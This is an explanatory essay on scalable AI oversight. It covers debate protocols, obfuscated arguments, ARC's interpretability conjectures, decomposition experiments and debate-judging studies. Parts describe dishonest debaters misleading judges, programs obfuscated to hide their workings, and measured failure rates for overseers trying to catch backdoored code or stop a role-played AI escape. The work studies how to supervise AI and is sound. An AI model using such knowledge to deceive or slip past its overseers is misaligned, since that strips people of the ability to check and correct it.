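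Longer arguments are harder to police. Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 100 chosen at random. The chance of finding the mistake is

100 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

In the other 9,999 cases, the judge sees exactly what they would see in a sound argument of the same length. If the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed at first, the judge's estimate that it is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.9975%. To have a 95% chance of catching the mistake, the judge would have to check 950,000 steps.

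The result is very different if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If the conclusion would survive unless at least 10% of the steps were false, 100 random checks would expose a failed argument with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

A judge can trust an argument that is short enough to check or that would still hold if it contained quite a few mistakes. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

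An honest debater may be sure that an argument is sound because they have seen thousands of similar cases, but have no way to convey that experience to the judge. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can reasonably be 90% confident in far more conclusions than they could justify to a layperson, because they rely on concepts the layperson doesn't have. When an argument is spelled out, the judge's small doubts about each step also accumulate. If it needs 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.65% sure of each step.

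### Making the honest debater's job affordable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, remove the problem for arguments that the debaters can work through in full. In the simplest version, the debaters disagree about the output of a program. Take a program that starts with 3 and doubles it eight times, which gives 768. A dishonest debater claims the answer is 784, and the opponent asks for values along the way:

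1. After four doublings, the dishonest debater says 49. The opponent knows it should be 48, so the mistake is in the first half.
2. After two doublings, the answer is 12, which is right. The mistake comes later.
3. After three doublings, the answer is 24, also right. The judge now has one step to check, and 24 doubled is 48, not 49.

A program with a million steps would need about 20 questions. The honest side can always find the mistake because it can run the program itself.

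The general theorem covers any problem that a program can solve in T steps, including programs that make random choices. The honest debater needs at most about T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The honest debater is significantly more likely to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

But a person must be able to judge each of the T steps. Suppose an AI reached its answer in 10,000 steps of its own, and rewriting them as steps a person could judge cubed that number. The debaters would then have to work through a trillion steps. They could instead treat the AI's neural network as the program, but the debate would then establish only what the network's answer is, not whether to believe it.

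### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to defeat obfuscated arguments while keeping debates short. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction claimed, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

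Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and both sides know that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator can say so, and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. It also gives the original claim no chance, because that needs all ten. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says 90% is too low, the expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can gain only if it has information about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities that keep a dishonest prover's average gains low.

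With this protection, an honest prover can fail even with a correct argument, because the estimator can respond to any argument by doubting each part slightly. The theorem therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the changes are coordinated in the most damaging way.

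For example, suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies support the drug. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If someone picks those two at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. If the argument needed all 12 subclaims to be true, someone could make it fail by picking one at random to be wrong, each with a 1 in 12 chance, so ρ would be 12.

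An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

Stability also affects how much computation is needed. With d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/20,736 when ρ is 12. Detecting the smaller reward as reliably as the larger one would multiply the bound on the estimator's work by about 6,600. That bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for 12. This is a problem because the method saves most when ρ is much smaller than q, which is only possible if q isn't tiny.

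The prover must also be able to judge every subclaim in the tree correctly. A Go network fails this condition if it evaluates whole positions well but can't predict which groups of stones will live. The protocol would then reject the network's evaluation even when it was right. Rejecting a correct judgment is safer than accepting a wrong one, but a system trained this way could lose to one whose developers trusted the network without checking it.

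### Programs that hide their workings

Someone can also hide an explanation on purpose. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it produces the same outputs but reveals as little as possible about how it computes them. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated copy came from.

Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore doing this by making many small random changes to a circuit, none of which alters what it computes. They use reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone. Their construction relies on unproved assumptions about how random these circuits look.

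Suppose a programmer writes a short, clear chess program and obfuscates it. The programmer has a good explanation of its moves, but people who have only the obfuscated copy may have no practical way to recover that explanation, even though they can read every instruction. ARC's *ELK prize results* raises this possibility as an objection to proposals for making AI systems report what they know. People could use an obfuscated model only by running it and looking at the output.

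Obfuscation shows that having all of a network's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the reasons for its answers. But ARC looks for worst cases. Nothing suggests that ordinary training hides a network's workings as thoroughly as obfuscation does, and researchers have explained parts of real networks.

The reasons for an answer can matter even when the answer is right. In another ARC example, a camera points at a diamond. The picture may show the diamond because it is there, or because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. An AI that predicts the picture correctly could be relying on either mechanism. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two such mechanisms could, in theory, be impossible to tell apart in practice.

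### Does striking behaviour always have an explanation?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the predicted 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

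The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output if the circuit behaves randomly, so there should be about 1,024 cases. The probability of having none is roughly

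e^(−1,024) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

Some circuits do have the property, for simple reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns zeros at the end into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is an efficient program that takes a circuit and a written hint about its structure, and checks for a certain property that would be an unlikely coincidence in a random circuit. The program would accept some reasonably short hint for every circuit with the property, but no hint for 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that "no" answers to problems in NP also have short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt that. Allowing 1% of exceptions makes the conjecture much weaker, because a hint then only has to make the property unsurprising, not prove that the circuit has it.

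ARC cares about the conjecture because of trained networks. A network that predicts text far better than a random one has a very surprising property, and if the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that such networks can be explained. The principle does allow for chance. In a comment, ARC's Jacob Hilton notes that ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen without needing a reason.

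The conjecture would be of limited help to a tree of people, because hints could exist without anyone being able to find them quickly. ARC suspects that hints need be only slightly longer than the circuit, but a hint for a network with a billion parameters could still be billions of symbols long. And ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous, whether or not people can understand them.

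ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal that ARC adopted in 2025, which is to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, testing a million random inputs would miss the misbehavior about 99.9% of the time. An explanation of the network might reveal the danger without anyone finding such an input.

### Proofs that AI found and people then understood

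In 2026, mathematics produced clear examples of justifications that were very hard to find but much easier to check. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was the conjecture that every method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a faster method, with a proof that the program Lean could check line by line. Anthropic released its own refutation soon after.

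Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, report that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible speed. A month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore ideas, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. So a justification that experts could read had existed for decades before anyone found it.

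The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a similar case. It concerns formulas that take many yes-or-no inputs, multiply at most d of them together at a time, and give a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if the result varies enough, some single input must have a substantial influence on it. This implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof shows that the influence is at least about 1/d⁶.

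Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, did not yet understand the proof when he announced it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed it anyway because Lean had certified it and because human experts had gone through and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. Checking every line by computer protects against such hidden mistakes, and so against obfuscated arguments, as long as people can state the claim precisely.

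A question tree could check these proofs too, because each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. But finding them took a sense of which constructions were worth trying, and reading a finished proof doesn't teach that. Simplifying the refutation did not enable the experts to find the next one, just as later mathematicians could prove Ramanujan's results without sharing his insight. Lacking that skill hardly matters for a single theorem, but a tree that has to match the AI on new problems would need it, or would be limited to checking proofs the AI proposes.

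### Are positional and perceptual judgments like this?

Some chess judgments have justifications short enough to check. "White wins by giving up the queen" may have a short justification that only a strong player or a program would find but a weaker player can check. AlphaZero's bishop move was an example. Such arguments are fragile because a single overlooked reply can refute a line that works against the other 29, so checking replies at random is a poor test. The judge needs an opponent good enough to find the refuting reply. If neither side can find it, the position is like an obfuscated argument.

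"White has a slight advantage" must be a claim about how players of a certain strength tend to do from a position, since with perfect play every position is a win for one side or a draw. The evidence for it is a record of games. A person can check that record, but can check whether it covers similar positions only if someone can say what makes positions similar.

Perceptual judgments may often be easier to check than the length of their justifications suggests. A verdict on a scan might rest on a million weak clues of equal weight, which would take one person 35 days to read. But if 60% of them pointed towards disease, someone who read 1,000 at random, in about 17 minutes, would almost certainly find a clear majority pointing the same way. Because few of the clues matter individually, the argument can contain many mistakes and still hold. A closer verdict takes longer to check. If only 50.5%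 of the clues pointed towards disease, the person would need to read about 90,000 of them, which would take 25 hours.

The shortcut works less well when a few clues largely determine the answer, because a random sample may miss them. It also requires the person to understand each clue. Someone without a radiologist's training could sample patches from a mammogram and count a specialist's answers about them, but would have to trust each answer. Biopsies or later scans could show how often the specialist had been right, and a good record would justify relying on the next answer without explaining it.

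## What happened when people and models worked by decomposition?

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that Ought ran in the autumn of 2018 to learn how hard it is to split thinking into short pieces. 103 programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need some mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The relay teams started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

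That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, about what one person might need, but the players were spread very unevenly across the problems. Fifteen problems got five players or fewer, and the relay might have solved some of these with more time. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed because of a mistake in a single line of code. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which players couldn't do in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and using up the whole turn reading them. Turns went best when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But somebody first had to understand the problem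 well enough to see that it needed one.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) later tried a task that should be easier, checking an argument that someone else had already split up. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then defended the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

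Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. With two levels of argument, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the cut-off after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their maturity. Anyone who read the whole review would learn that one character had finished college, but the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One reviewer clearly liked a film, but showed it over a long paragraph about the heroine's bad luck, in which no single sentence said much about the film's quality.

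These judges needed to see the rest of the review, but they didn't need special expertise. Dai predicted that translators would lose their skill if they saw only fragments, and in this experiment seeing only fragments had a similar effect on ordinary reading. Ought expected larger trees to recover more of the context, but the experiment stopped at two levels and couldn't show whether two were better than one.

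### Wentworth's argument from organisations

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody should have expected the relay to work, because people in companies already divide up thinking badly. In a deliberately one-sided post, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what the business needs writes a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who knew both. He thinks businesses still have no good general solution to this problem, though they have had centuries and plenty of money to find one.

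Owners and lawyers do produce usable contracts, so the contract example shows only that dividing the work has a disadvantage. But iterated amplification is supposed to be competitive, so even a moderate disadvantage could matter.

Wei Dai, who has his own doubts about HCH, questioned the comparison because economists blame much of the waste in organisations on people wanting different things, while the copies in HCH share one goal and their labour is free and unlimited. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had trouble coordinating. He thinks the harder problem is getting information, such as whose work caused a result. A commenter described housemates who trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating pandemic rules, until they agreed to charge a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The price helped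 because nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else. A person dividing a budget among subquestions has similar trouble telling how much each one is worth.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted the relay's troubles before anyone played. He expected one of the harder problems to take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, and said he would have been much more hopeful if players had 30 minutes each. Shah also noted that a tree of AI systems can use the same model in every position, so its designers could put a lot of effort into one good procedure for working together, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed that this difference was real, and said proposals should rely on it openly and researchers should test it on people now.

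Another reply was that iterated amplification retrains its model after every round, so the first tree doesn't have to solve hard problems, only do better than one of its members. In the relay, a single member is a player with ten minutes, who would rarely finish a problem that takes at least 20, so four solutions out of 40 might count as progress. However, a participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that problems got solved when one person ignored them and worked out the whole answer alone. If so, the relay helped mainly by giving each problem more chances to reach someone quick enough to solve it alone.

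### A million steps without a mistake

With language models, researchers can run much larger experiments and use the same worker in every position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

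In the new system, called MAKER, each call to a model makes a single move. The model sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. The system asks again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

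1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, the chance of getting through the whole puzzle is:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that every move is right |
|---:|---:|
| 1 (no voting) | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. It made all the moves correctly.

Voting works this well only because the subtasks are so small. If one call had to make 1,000 moves in a row, two calls would seldom agree on all of them. By the paper's formulas, a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would cost more than 10,000 times as much to run in blocks of 1,000 moves as one move at a time. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of moves on which several votes were wrong. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time.

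But this puzzle has a known rule, and every prompt contained it. With an even number of disks, a player can solve it by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move of another disk. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one. A prompt for a tacit skill couldn't include the rule, because nobody can state it.

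Voting can also lower accuracy when the voters lack skill. If each vote on a Go position were right only 40% of the time and the other votes agreed on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes would lower accuracy to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models choose how to split a task and then vote on the split. The results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but multiplication has known rules too. They leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or only one that is too hard to find.

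### Tasks that leave something to judgment

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested what is left for a model to do once software handles the rule-following parts of a task. Nine models had to turn plain-English requests into edits to a 3D scene. They first did the whole job themselves, and then ordinary software took over most of the work of identifying the objects and operation each request referred to.

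| Model | Whole task | With software doing the rule-based parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smallest (about 0.5 billion parameters) | 27% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 90% |

Splitting the task brought the smallest model almost up to the level of the best one, but it barely helped the best one. The smallest model did not catch up at naming an unlabelled shape from a description of its features, which Gowda found no way to split. It got 67% of these questions right both before and after the change, while the two strongest models got 100%. A person or model still has to recognise what is there, and here the better-trained models did that better. There were only nine of these questions, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence from bird photographs and X-rays.

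Decomposition can also make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested models on factual questions, sometimes with a correct plan of subquestions to follow. In one case, a model answered correctly when asked directly, apparently by a shortcut, but got the intermediate facts wrong when it followed the plan. In another, the model had all the facts but needed the plan to combine them. So a plan helps a model that has the intermediate facts, and can hurt one that has only a direct link between question and answer. Expert intuitions may often be direct links of this kind.

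The best way to split a task also varies. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), plans with parts that can run in parallel clearly did best on writing and reading comprehension, while step-by-step reasoning was among the best methods for maths. So decomposition can help with writing, which calls for judgment. But the study tested language models that had already learned to write, so it doesn't show that decomposition could supply that skill to a tree of people who lack it.

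### Helping a judge who knows less

Researchers have tested debate far more than question trees. Debate is relevant to question trees because the judge also lacks an expert's skill and has to rely on pieces of an argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, whose results depended on who could see the evidence. In 2022, short debates about written passages did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds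 that these experiments made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and that many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from finding the right passage, which a question tree could also do.

Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short turns. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but its judges still ended up not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When several people judged together with weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

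Language models gained less from judging debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and adding more model judges didn't reliably help. In panels of copies of one model, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone incorrect one. This suggests that copies of the same model may not reliably correct one another when they fill every position in a tree.

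In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them.

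A critic of a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input, but no such input can show that a translation sounds slightly wrong. Elasky and colleagues say it is still only a hypothesis that their result carries over to tasks that are harder to check.

They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and that further replies made no difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models and found that an extra reply helped, especially when the judge was weak. Training with a weakened judge and the extra reply led to almost as much accuracy as training with the normal judge and no extra reply. Very weak judges may do even better if the two sides cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers settled their differences step by step. Compared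 with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

### When the gap in strength grows

Iterated amplification would have to keep working as models became more capable than the people who started the process. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets harder. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

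The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so three links that each work 80% of the time give a chain that works 51% of the time. With the best number of links for each game, the chance of success at a gap of 400 points is:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---:|
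| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one traitor among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. At larger gaps the rates generally fall further, and debate levels off at about 50%. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better at debate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

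Engels and colleagues got these figures by extending straight lines fitted to the results of single games, and nobody ran the chains. A single model was the overseer in three of the games, while in Mafia five villagers discussed their suspicions and voted. A tree of overseers that divided the work might do better, or it might lose context as Ought's judges did.

### The comparison that nobody has run

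No experiment has yet compared a tree of non-experts with a skill learned from millions of trials, giving both sides the same data and a stated budget. The relay players already knew how to program, and Ought's judges already knew how to read. MAKER had the rule it needed, and in the debates a strong model did the expert reasoning. The closest test is probably the one in which crowd workers described birds and a program identified the species, but the program did the learning.

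Go would suit such an experiment, because researchers could check the tree's answers against the results of finished games. If a thousand people divided up the 30 million positions used to train AlphaGo's first network and spent ten seconds on each, they would finish in just over ten eight-hour working days. It would be harder to write down what they noticed in a form that other people could apply to a new position. To measure what the splitting itself added, researchers could give the same total time to people who simply practised. The reading alone would take about 83,000 hours, enough for eight beginners to study Go for 10,000 hours each.
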